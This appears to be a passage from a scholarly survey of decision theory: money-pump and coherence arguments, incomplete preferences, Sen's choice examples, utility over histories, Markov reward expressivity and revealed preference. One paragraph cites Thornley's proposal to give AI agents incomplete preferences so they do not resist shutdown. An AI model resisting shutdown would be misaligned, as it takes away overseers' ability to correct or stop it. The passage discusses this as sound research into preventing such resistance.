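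The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy excludes Y because it is worse than X. Taking Z would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and she would have taken X because she foresaw that both later options were worse.

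Gustafsson considers a policy much like this one and accepts that it would defeat his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. By the time of the last offer, the album with a dollar is gone, and he thinks that letting it influence the choice would be like worrying about a sunk cost. But Thornley doesn't need rationality to require the policy. If an agent can follow it without going against any preference, the gaps in its preferences don't force it to lose anything. Gustafsson's rule of caution applies even to someone who is certain how she will choose later, which he admits may seem puzzling. Someone who knows that she would keep the album risks nothing by swapping the egg for it, so it's hard to see why she should be cautious.

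If this is right, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom are also weakened, because they all assume completeness. His arguments against cycles still apply to agents with incomplete preferences, since they do not rely on that assumption.

Thornley disputes a broader claim, common in writing about AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that agents must maximise expected utility or else choose options that are worse by their own standards. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey are not about such losses. Dutch book arguments, in which someone accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Some critics replied that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly.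 That is a fair complaint about his title, but it does not supply the missing argument for completeness.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the defence into a formal rule. At each point the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences and chooses any of them that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids both the money pumps that would force it to lose and those that would only allow it to, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Gustafsson defends this condition without assuming completeness.

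Critics think that an agent following the rule would lose the incomplete preferences that the rule was meant to protect. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance, or change themselves, in ways that complete their preferences. For example, suppose a charity wants to build clinics and protect forests, and has no rate of exchange between them. A coin flip will decide which choice it faces. On heads it can have ten clinics or one forest, and on tails one clinic or ten forests. If it waits and chooses arbitrarily, it may take the forest on heads and the clinic on tails, an average of half a clinic and half a forest. If it plans to take the clinics on heads and the forests on tails, it averages five of each. Any charity that prefers more of both would commit to that plan, and to an observer it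 would then look as though it had a rate of exchange.

Petersen's rule also excludes the bad plan, but it leaves three others: clinics on heads and forests on tails, clinics in both cases, or forests in both cases. The charity may adopt any of them, so its preferential gap remains. Once it has chosen a plan, though, it will behave as some charity with complete preferences would. One critic, commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, objects that completion still happens and that the rule merely moves it to the first step.

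Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred hay. For agents that fail to foresee some of their options, Petersen proves a limit on how far their behaviour can come to look complete. It comes to look no more complete unless new options appear, and then the number of mutually incomparable options sets the limit.

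The gap in the agent's preferences seems real in the sense that the agent could have acted otherwise without any change in its preferences, but an observer who sees a single run of choices may be unable to detect it. The rule also has a practical drawback, since the agent has to keep track of the options it has passed up. Some critics add that anyone who can build an agent with gaps and such a rule could as easily build one with complete preferences, which would not need the rule.

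That last objection does not account for why someone might want gaps in an agent's preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but do not resist being shut down. Complete preferences would not serve that purpose, even if they were just as easy to build.

### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond argued for an ordering in 1988 without using a dealer or money. His argument concerns decision trees, diagrams in which each branching point is a choice or a chance event and each path ends in a consequence. It can be put in three premises:

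1. An agent's norms permit at least one choice at every choice point in every finite tree.
2. Which consequences are acceptable depends only on which consequences the tree makes possible, and not on its shape.
3. At any later point, the norms permit exactly what they would permit if the tree began there.

These imply that the permitted choices are the highest-ranked ones in a complete and transitive ordering of consequences. If the trees include chance events, independence also follows, and adding continuity gives expected utility.

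This excludes cycles. If the traveller chooses from all three cities at once, her norms must accept at least one, say Cardiff. If she can instead either take Bangkok immediately or move on to a choice between Cardiff and Amsterdam, the possible consequences are the same, so Cardiff must still be acceptable. But she must treat the later choice as a fresh one, and there her norms permit only Amsterdam. The same contradiction arises whichever city her norms accept at first.

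Preferences with gaps fail too. Suppose the owner of the egg permits either option when choosing between the album and the egg with a dollar, and either when choosing between the album and the egg alone, but never takes the egg alone when she could have it with a dollar. If the album is acceptable out of all three, she may pass up the egg with a dollar and move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. She permits both there, so the egg alone is also acceptable out of the three. But in a tree that leads to a choice between the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, she would reject the egg alone. So the album can't be acceptable out of the three, and only the egg with a dollar is left. This conflicts with what she does when a longer tree ends in a choice between the album and the egg with a dollar, because she permits the album there.

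Thornley's policy escapes Hammond's argument by breaking the rule about later points. An owner who follows the policy may take the egg alone if she starts with a choice between the egg and the album, but not if she has already turned down the egg plus a dollar. Petersen uses the same kind of tree as Hammond to prove that agents who choose this way avoid sure losses. Hammond's argument therefore shows that agents with gaps in their preferences must pay attention to how they reached a choice. Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether this is irrational.

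Hammond's argument doesn't need a measure of loss, because it relies on inconsistency between decision trees instead. It assumes a single agent whose norms stay the same from one decision point to the next, and a complete list of options drawn up before the agent acts. It also assumes that any set of consequences can be arranged in any decision tree, which is doubtful if some consequences include how the agent arrived at them.

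### Making sense of someone

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that some coherence is a condition of having attitudes at all. James Dreier has defended decision theory along related lines, using its conditions to say what it is to have preferences in the first place. Put simply, the argument is:

1. We can attribute beliefs and preferences to someone only by finding a pattern that makes sense of what they do and say.
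2. Attitudes that were not at least roughly coherent would not make sense of anything.
3. So anyone who has beliefs and preferences has roughly coherent ones.

Davidson compared preference with length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect that we had measured badly or were not measuring length, rather than conclude that lengths can form a cycle.

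This seems to explain why nobody could have completely incoherent preferences. If a person chose tea over coffee, coffee over tea and everything over everything else, with no difference in the circumstances, we would have no grounds for saying that she preferred anything. But "roughly" is too weak for a representation theorem, which needs every preference to fit. The academic with three contracts has cyclic preferences, and we understand her well because we know she cares about both titles and pay. We also understand the owner of the egg and the album, and we would understand her less if we made up a ranking of the two.

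An interpreter can often remove a cycle in an agent's preferences by describing the options in more detail. This makes the agent coherent, but it also makes coherence easier to achieve. An interpreter also has to decide whose behaviour to make sense of before looking for a pattern in it. A committee's votes may be puzzling if we treat them as the choices of one agent but quite clear if we look at its members.

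### Will competition produce coherent agents?

The arguments so far are about what rationality requires. In AI safety, writers such as Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have used similar ideas to predict what advanced systems will be like. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of mental tasks:

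1. Anyone who violates an axiom of expected utility theory is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss.
2. AGI will not be open to such trades.
3. So AGI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

The first premise fails for continuity. An agent that gives absolute priority to avoiding a terrible outcome will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of it, and will also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though its caution may seem excessive. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump. Contrary to Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model an AGI's behaviour, but he does not argue the point in detail.

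The argument for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make AGI competent, and that being exploitable is a form of incompetence. Bales doubts that this work would go into removing exploitability. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies keep majority voting anyway, presumably because few people try to exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages.

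An exploiter would have to know an AGI's preferences and control the goods it wants. Even a perfectly coherent system would still be vulnerable to fraud, threats and rivals with better information, so coherence gives it little protection. Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could have put into making it better at, say, finance, and fully maximising expected utility is computationally intractable when the agent represents the world in fine detail.

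An incoherent AGI also would not necessarily want a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences must drop or reverse one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will spend resources on getting A instead of C, which the original system would consider worse than wasting them. The loss that the argument predicts here depends on treating the system and its successor as one lasting agent.

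*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds evidence from economics. It cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, and by von Widekind on how such preferences can be evolutionarily stable. Competition might protect people by lowering prices. If several dealers try to exploit the same traveller, each has a reason to undercut the others, so the traveller pays less to go round the cycle.

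Bales still allows a weaker prediction, that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AGI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it meets often or where others are likely to exploit it. Grace (2021) takes a similar position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues, against Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that coherence arguments give some reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

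Grace has also asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. Suppose it considers an apple worth exactly one dollar and also exactly two. It will buy an apple for two dollars and then sell it for one. We say that it has lost a dollar, but each trade was fine by its own standards, so those standards also imply that one dollar is as good as two. It therefore has no more reason to trust the judgement that it lost something than the judgements that led it to trade. From the same starting point, it could reason its way to being less coherent. Grace observes that people seem to become more coherent over time, but she wants an explanation that would also apply to very different minds.

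Part of the answer may be that cycles take time as well as money. An agent that compares Cardiff with Amsterdam, Amsterdam with Bangkok and Bangkok with Cardiff, switching each time to the one it prefers, may never finish deciding. It would do better to treat the three as equal and look for a fourth option. But saving time helps only if the agent wants to get on with something else, so this argument again relies on a preference outside the cycle. Most people who would pay to go round a cycle have such preferences, since they want their money for other things and count it as lost when they see where it went. If a system has no such preference, the reason to avoid cycles has to come from someone else, such as a developer who wants the money back.

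## How outcomes are described, and when any behaviour counts as maximising utility

A money pump works only if the ticket the traveller gets back counts as the same outcome as the ticket she gave up. If "a ticket to Cardiff" and "a ticket to Cardiff after three swaps" are different outcomes, she hasn't returned to the outcome she started with. By describing outcomes more finely, a modeller can fit a utility function to agents that respond to the menu of options, the past or how they act, but it is difficult to know how much detail to allow.

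### The last apple

In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it. He would like an apple, but he thinks it rude to take the last one, so he takes nothing. He would have taken one if there had been two, and nothing about him seems irrational.

He nevertheless breaks what economists call contraction consistency, the condition that an agent who chooses an option from a large menu should also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. When the guest can take the red apple, the green apple or nothing, he takes the red apple. When someone removes the green apple, he takes nothing. No preference ordering of the three options fits both choices, because he would have to rank the red apple above nothing in the first case and below it in the second.

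In another of Sen's examples, someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the longer menu is evidence about the host. Sen also describes a visitor who would be glad to end up in the most comfortable chair in the room but unwilling to pick it himself. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) uses the term "process significance" for preferences that depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it.

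The usual solution is to treat taking the last apple as a separate outcome. Suppose that taking an apple and leaving another has a utility of 1, taking nothing has 0 and taking the last apple has −1. If the basket holds two apples, the guest maximises utility by taking one. If it holds only one, he does so by taking nothing. His choices are no longer inconsistent because taking an apple is a different outcome in each case. The same method works when preferences depend on past events or on how someone acts. If someone wants meat today because she had fish yesterday, the outcome becomes "meat the day after fish". If someone cares how he earns his money, honest and dishonest earnings become separate outcomes. One can restate many moral rules as goals in this way.

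So a utility model can represent all of these agents if the outcomes record whatever the agents respond to. One drawback is that the ranking then includes comparisons that no choice could reveal. The guest can never face a choice between taking the last apple and taking an apple that leaves another behind, but completeness requires him to rank the two.

Another approach, which Sen also considered, keeps the outcomes as they are and restricts the options. The guest first rules out rude actions and then picks the best of what remains. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) points out that the two approaches lead to the same choices in Sen's examples, and quotes his warning that the enlarged ranking is "a devised construction and need not have any intuitive plausibility seen as preference". If the guest badly wants the last apple, giving it a utility of −1 predicts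 what he will do but misdescribes what he wants. The enlarged ranking is also specific to one problem, so a modeller must redo it whenever the norms change, whereas "rule out rude actions first" applies to any dinner.

### Which differences count

The economist Peter Diamond raised a harder case in 1967 as an objection to using the independence axiom in social choices. In a hospital version of it, one kidney is available, and two patients, Ann and Bob, need it equally and have equal claims to it. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. Independence then implies that tossing a coin between them is also as good as giving it to Ann, because replacing Bob with Ann in half of the lottery doesn't change how good the lottery is. If each outcome has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. But many people think that tossing the coin is better, because it gives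 both patients a fair chance.

Describing the outcomes more finely solves this too. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" has a utility of 1 and "Ann gets the kidney without a draw" has 0.8, and likewise for Bob, then the toss has an expected utility of 1 and beats giving the kidney directly to either of them.

But if modellers may always add a distinction, no one can ever break an axiom. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule to prevent this. Modellers should distinguish two outcomes when some difference between them would justify a preference for one over the other, and should otherwise count them as the same outcome. Skipping the draw is unfair, which is a reason to prefer one outcome to the other, so the hospital may distinguish them. Rudeness is presumably a reason as well.

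Broome tested the rule on Maurice, who has cyclic preferences about his holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice could defend these preferences by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, this defence succeeds only if it is rational to care about that difference. If there is nothing cowardly about avoiding the mountains, the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome and Maurice's preferences are irrational.

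The rule gives the axioms content again, but only by relying on judgements about what it is rational to care about. Anyone who thinks that rationality is just consistency, and that people may care about anything, cannot make those judgements. They could instead use Arrow's rule and include everything that matters to the agent, but this rules out fewer preferences. The traveller with cyclic preferences can say that she cares which city she has turned down, so "Cardiff instead of Bangkok" and "Cardiff instead of Amsterdam" are different outcomes. Her three choices then involve six outcomes and form no cycle. We can at least ask the traveller whether she really cares about this, which we can't do with a thermostat.

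### A utility function for every policy

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) extends the redescription of outcomes to whole histories, which include everything the agent observed and did. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history so far. Any policy then maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy from beginning to end, and 0 to all others. An agent with that policy always gets 1, the highest possible utility.

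For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above. The history "18 degrees, on; 19 degrees, on; 20 degrees, off" gets a utility of 1. If the last action were "on", the history would get 0, because that action breaks the rule. The thermostat follows its rule in all weather, so its expected utility is 1 whatever probabilities we assign to the weather.

Shah's version gives the agent 1 at each step for taking the action that the policy prescribes, and 0 for any other action. The correct history then gets 3 and the faulty one 2. This version also ranks what the agent can do after a mistake. Once the heating has stayed on at 20 degrees, returning to the rule is still better than breaking it again, whereas the all-or-nothing version gives every continuation 0.

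A broken thermostat that turns the heating on only above 20 degrees also maximises utility, since we can build the utility function from its policy instead. So does a robot that only twitches, if its utility function assigns 1 to every twitch. Shah adds an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and one that looks up its actions in a randomly filled table.

This is why we can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it has a utility function. Suppose we have seen the thermostat turn the heating on at 18 and 19 degrees, and someone tells us that it maximises utility. One utility function rewards turning the heating off at 20 degrees and another rewards leaving it on, and both fit what we have seen. To find the right one, we would need to know the thermostat's policy, and then we could predict its behaviour without the utility function.

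Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem remains true, but most of its conditions concern lotteries. If we see only which history an agent brings about, transitivity is the one condition we can test. We can never observe a violation of it, because the agent lives through one history and we can always rank that history first. Even the traveller who pays three dollars to get back to Cardiff may have wanted a history with three swaps in it.

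The argument counts against inferring an agent's goals merely from the fact that its behaviour maximises something. It is weaker where we know about the agent's preferences in some other way, for instance that the traveller wants to keep her three dollars. Grace replies along these lines that coherence constrains the combination of an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs, so behaviour that someone could rationalise need not be coherent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* defends a link between coherence and goals but accepts Shah's argument as technically sound.

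Shah also expects a system that maximises an explicit utility function inside it to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Training could have a similar effect. If developers score a system only on its results, one that wastes energy going round in circles will score badly. But in both cases the conclusion depends on how people build the system. Shah points out that no coherence theorem rules out a twitching robot with a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the robot does, though he agrees that nobody would build one.

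### Utility over states, and simple utility

One way to make the claim informative again is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at each moment. For example, a device might have two positions, left and right, and be able to stay where it is or move to the other, with its total utility being the sum over all moments. If one position has higher utility, the device maximises utility by going there and staying. Twitching constantly between the two maximises utility only if they are equally good, and then every other behaviour does too, so no utility function of this kind favours twitching.

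Utility over states also makes the money pump argument work again, since the traveller ends up with the same ticket and three dollars less. But it rules out reasonable preferences about how a state came about. Whether Ann got the kidney after a fair draw or a doctor simply gave it to her, the resulting states can be alike in every respect that matters now. Someone who wants to climb a mountain wants more than to be at the top. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about states either.

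The modeller can avoid this problem by adding a record of the past to the state, which lets the hospital distinguish the two cases. But if the record is complete, every history ends in a different state, so the construction that rewards any policy works again.

A different restriction allows utilities over histories but requires them to be simple. Suppose a thermostat can receive ten different readings and runs for three steps, so it may have to act after any of 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences of readings. If someone chooses the action for each sequence by tossing a coin, the resulting policy usually has no description much shorter than the full table of 1,110 actions, and a utility function that singles out the policy has to contain the same information. The goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" is far shorter, but attributing it to a thermostat can be wrong. If a thermostat had that goal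 and we gave it control of a window as well, we would expect it to open the window on a hot day, whereas an ordinary thermostat would go on switching the heating.

Requiring a simple utility function excludes the random table but not the twitcher, because "1 for every twitch" is very short. But the twitcher's policy is just as short, so the utility function adds nothing. A better test might be whether the goal is shorter to describe than the policy, across all the situations we want to predict. By that test, some human behaviour may be easier to describe by habits than by goals. For example, the guest's rule about last apples takes only one sentence. Any such test also depends on the language used, since "near 20 degrees" is short only for someone who already has the concept of temperature.

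### Rewards for single steps

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, uses another restriction. The designer gives the system a number, called a reward, after each step, and the system learns to make the total as large as possible. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising such a total. In the standard form, the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, not on anything earlier.

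Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show that some simple tasks have no such reward. Their main example has two states and two actions. Suppose that a robot passes through a left room and then a right room, whatever it does, and in each room it can press button 1 or button 2. The designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. There are four policies. Write V(1,2) for the total reward from pressing 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and r for the reward in each room:

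V(1,1) = r(left,1) + r(right,1)

V(2,2) = r(left,2) + r(right,2)

V(1,2) = r(left,1) + r(right,2)

V(2,1) = r(left,2) + r(right,1)

V(1,1) and V(2,2) add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do V(1,2) and V(2,1). Therefore V(1,1) + V(2,2) = V(1,2) + V(2,1). If both acceptable policies, which press different buttons, had a higher total than both unacceptable ones, the right side would be larger than the left. So no reward of this kind singles out the acceptable policies. If the robot goes back and forth between the rooms and later rewards count for less, each room's rewards get a positive weight, and the same argument applies.

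The obstacle is that the value of pressing a button in the right room depends on what the robot did in the left one. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do, has the same problem. Rewards can only partly capture some other tasks. If the designer wants to exclude only the policy of pressing 2 in both rooms, a reward of 1 for each press of button 1 ranks that policy last. But it also ranks pressing 1 in both rooms above the other two acceptable policies, and no reward can make all three equally good without making the excluded policy just as good.

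Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could single out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The method requires the designer to know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

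In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what an agent's preferences must be like for such a reward to exist. They start from preferences among lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a reward that depends on the whole history always exists. The reward for the latest step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history up to that step. In the two-room example, the robot would get a reward of 1 in the right room for pressing a different button from the one it pressed before. But calculating such rewards may require remembering everything that has happened.

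For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when we put the same step t before two different histories A and B. For each step there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The earlier step may shrink the difference between A and B, but it does so by the same factor for every pair of histories and can never reverse the ranking. One can also state the axiom using gambles instead of utilities. Suppose t is an hour's wait and γ(t) is 1. A coin toss between a good dinner after the wait and a poor dinner at once must then be as good as a toss between a poor dinner after the wait and a good dinner at once, because the agent doesn't mind which dinner the wait delays. If γ(t) is below 1, what comes after the step counts for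 less.

The five axioms hold if and only if the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. The robot's task violates the fifth axiom. After the robot presses button 1 on the left, pressing 2 on the right is better than pressing 1, so the axiom requires pressing 2 to be better when the right-hand step is considered on its own. After it presses button 2 on the left, pressing 1 on the right is better, so the axiom also requires the opposite ranking, which is a contradiction.

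Caution about risk can break the axiom as well. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1, each with probability ½, and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Adding 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 gives a total of exactly 1 every time. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the steady total, which it can get only by remembering the first result.

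The fix that worked for the apple also works for the two rooms. If the state in the right room records which button the robot has just pressed, a reward for single steps is enough. The restriction to such rewards therefore rules something out only if the description of states is fixed, because a designer who may add anything to the state can reward any policy.

Using several rewards at once has a similar effect. In the two rooms, one could score presses of button 1 and button 2 separately and require a minimum of each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for any set of deterministic policies (those that never choose at random), some combination of rewards singles out that set. Bowling and colleagues note that such combinations violate at least one of their axioms. This flexibility also makes them less useful for prediction, since a form of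 description that can fit every set of policies rules none out.

### Goals that depend on the whole decision

Hedges and colleagues change the formula rather than changing the outcomes to fit it. They describe a decision by its context, a function that gives the outcome of each available choice. For someone booking a flight, the context might be the price list. A goal is a rule that takes the whole context and returns the outcomes the agent considers good. They call this rule a quantifier. A selection function also takes the whole context, but returns the good choices. Both are higher-order functions, meaning they take another function as input.

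Maximising utility is one such rule. The context gives the utility of each choice, the quantifier "max" returns the highest utility available, and the selection function "arg max" returns the choices that lead to it. Other rules have the same form. For example, a diner might always order the second most expensive wine. If the bottles cost 20, 30 and 45 dollars, he orders the one at 30. If the 45-dollar bottle runs out, he orders the one at 20, though the one at 30 is still on the list, so he breaks contraction consistency, as the guest did.

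The diner needs to know only which prices are available. Other agents need to know how their choices lead to outcomes. Suppose three equally attractive beaches are reached by one, two and three highways respectively. A driver who worries about traffic jams heads for the beach with three highways. "Max" depends only on which outcomes the agent can reach, not on how many routes lead to them. Sen's guest also needs to know how choices lead to outcomes, since he takes an apple only if more than one choice leads to an apple. Another agent stays honest unless some dishonest action pays more than a threshold, and then takes whatever pays most.

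The most unusual example is a judge in a contest who wants only to have voted for the winner. Suppose three judges choose between two contestants by majority vote. If the other two judges both vote for contestant A, this judge must vote for A. If they split, either vote will do, because this judge's vote decides the contest. The judge is looking for a fixed point, a choice x that leads to the outcome x. We could give the judge a utility of 1 for voting with the winner and 0 otherwise. But as Hedges and colleagues point out, the modeller then has to work out who wins in each case before assigning the numbers. In their version, the agent's own rule includes that step.

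They accept that one can nearly always redescribe such agents as maximisers, and they don't say which kind of model to use. They argue that the causes differ even where the choices are the same. A diner who follows a habit isn't weighing up wines. A single rule describes his choices from every wine list, whereas a utility function over bottles would need rewriting for each one.

The broader formalism doesn't solve the problem of empty predictions, however. Any pattern of choice can be described by a selection function, so saying that an agent has one rules out even less than saying that it has a utility function. A particular rule, such as "choose the second most expensive option", does make definite predictions, as does a particular utility function. Hedges and colleagues' formalism lets modellers state more of these rules directly, but it doesn't provide evidence for any of them.

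### Measuring goal-directedness

Even if every system maximises some utility function, one can still ask how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2018. Xu and Rivera (2024) report in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the method compares two hypotheses about a system, that it is an agent pursuing a reward or that it is a mere device, and calculates the probability of the first given the system's behaviour. The approach draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that having beliefs and desires means behaving in a way that they describe well. Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds.

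Xu and Rivera wanted something easier to calculate. They compare different ways of generating a policy at random:

- pick any policy, with all policies equally likely
- pick a reward at random, then a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that reward
- pick a reward that is close to zero almost everywhere, then a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it

A policy that does well with rewards in only a few places usually has to plan several steps ahead, so they count the last method as the most goal-directed. A policy's score is the probability that a more goal-directed method would produce it, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed one would. They estimate this score by training a program to guess which method produced a given policy. If the two methods are equally common in the training data and the program gives the more goal-directed one a probability of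 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

This avoids the emptiness of the earlier construction, because the rewards are for states or single steps, and a policy scores highly only if it is unusually common among policies that do well on such rewards. In tests on 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Goal-directed policies did so less often and kept more states within reach. A device that never moves would therefore tend to score low. But the score depends on which rewards the researchers consider typical, and an agent whose goal is to stay put would score low too.

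Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with feedback on one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others with feedback on every token, as a rough analogue of rare and frequent rewards. A program trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models with feedback on ten tokens in between. Xu and Rivera call this result preliminary and acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of goal-directedness to check it against. Nobody had shown that the copies with less feedback were more goal-directed, so the program may have detected only the training method.

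## Inferring preferences from choices, and what the tests find

If modellers may redescribe outcomes after seeing what an agent did, they can always find a utility function that fits. Economists who infer preferences from choices prevent this by fixing the description in advance. In the simplest case, an outcome is a bundle of goods, such as four apples and two loaves of bread. The same bundle counts as the same outcome whenever a shopper buys it, so her choices can be inconsistent with each other.

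### What a purchase shows

Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938 because he wanted to rid economics of utility, which nobody could observe. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, economists say she has directly revealed a preference for x over y. If y cost less than x, the revealed preference is strict, because she could have bought y and spent the difference on more of something. The inference assumes that she knew she could have y, likes having more, and keeps the same ranking from one purchase to the next.

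The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she has revealed a preference for x over a different bundle y, she never reveals one for y over x. This shopper breaks it:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | She buys | She pays | The other week's bundle would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

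A shopper buys a different bundle in each of two weeks, and each week the other bundle would have cost her $2 less. If she always prefers having more, no ranking of bundles fits both purchases.

The generalised axiom covers chains of purchases. If she reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, she must not buy z at prices where x would have cost less. The axiom also allows her to buy different bundles at the same prices if she likes them equally.

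Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits all of them. His proof also shows how to build one. We look for a utility level U and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for any two purchases i and j,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at prices i − cost of bundle i at prices i)

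Suppose the shopper had instead bought six apples and two loaves in week 1, and two apples and six loaves in week 2. Each week, the bundle she bought cost $10 and the other bundle would have cost $14. We can set both U's to 0 and both λ's to 1, since 0 is less than 14 − 10. The utility of a apples and b loaves is then the lower of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10. In week 1 she could afford only bundles for which a + 2b is at most 10, so none had a utility above 0, and the one she bought had exactly 0. The same reasoning applies to week 2. Many other functions would also fit her choices, so we can't use the theorem to determine how much she likes apples.

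The test can detect inconsistency only if the budgets cross. If prices never change and the shopper just gets richer, any list of purchases that uses up her money will pass. Afriat also proposed scoring shoppers who fail by the fraction to which every budget must shrink to remove the contradictions. A fully consistent shopper scores 1, and the shopper in the table scores 0.8 because each bundle she rejected cost 80 per cent of what she spent.

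### Choice patterns or states of mind

A shopper who passes the test chooses as if she had a utility function. That leaves open whether her preferences are just patterns in her choices or, as Hausman holds, states of mind that help to cause her choices. In an example from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes that it is closed. An observer who sees them make the same choice needs to know what they believe to work out what each prefers.

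Thoma replies that we should describe options as the agents see them. Described that way, Tony chose from a list that didn't include Pizza Vesuvio, and a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose. Hausman objects that watching Tony would then no longer show us what he chose. Hausman adds that "what Tony would choose if he believed both were open" describes a disposition that depends on a belief, which makes it a state of mind.

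Another dispute is about whether preferences can explain choices. If preferring falafel means nothing more than choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. Kate Vredenburgh answers with a theory of causation in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A pattern of choices might then explain a further choice, but only if we could change the pattern separately from the choice it explains. Christopher Clarke points out that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so its everyday meaning doesn't settle the matter.

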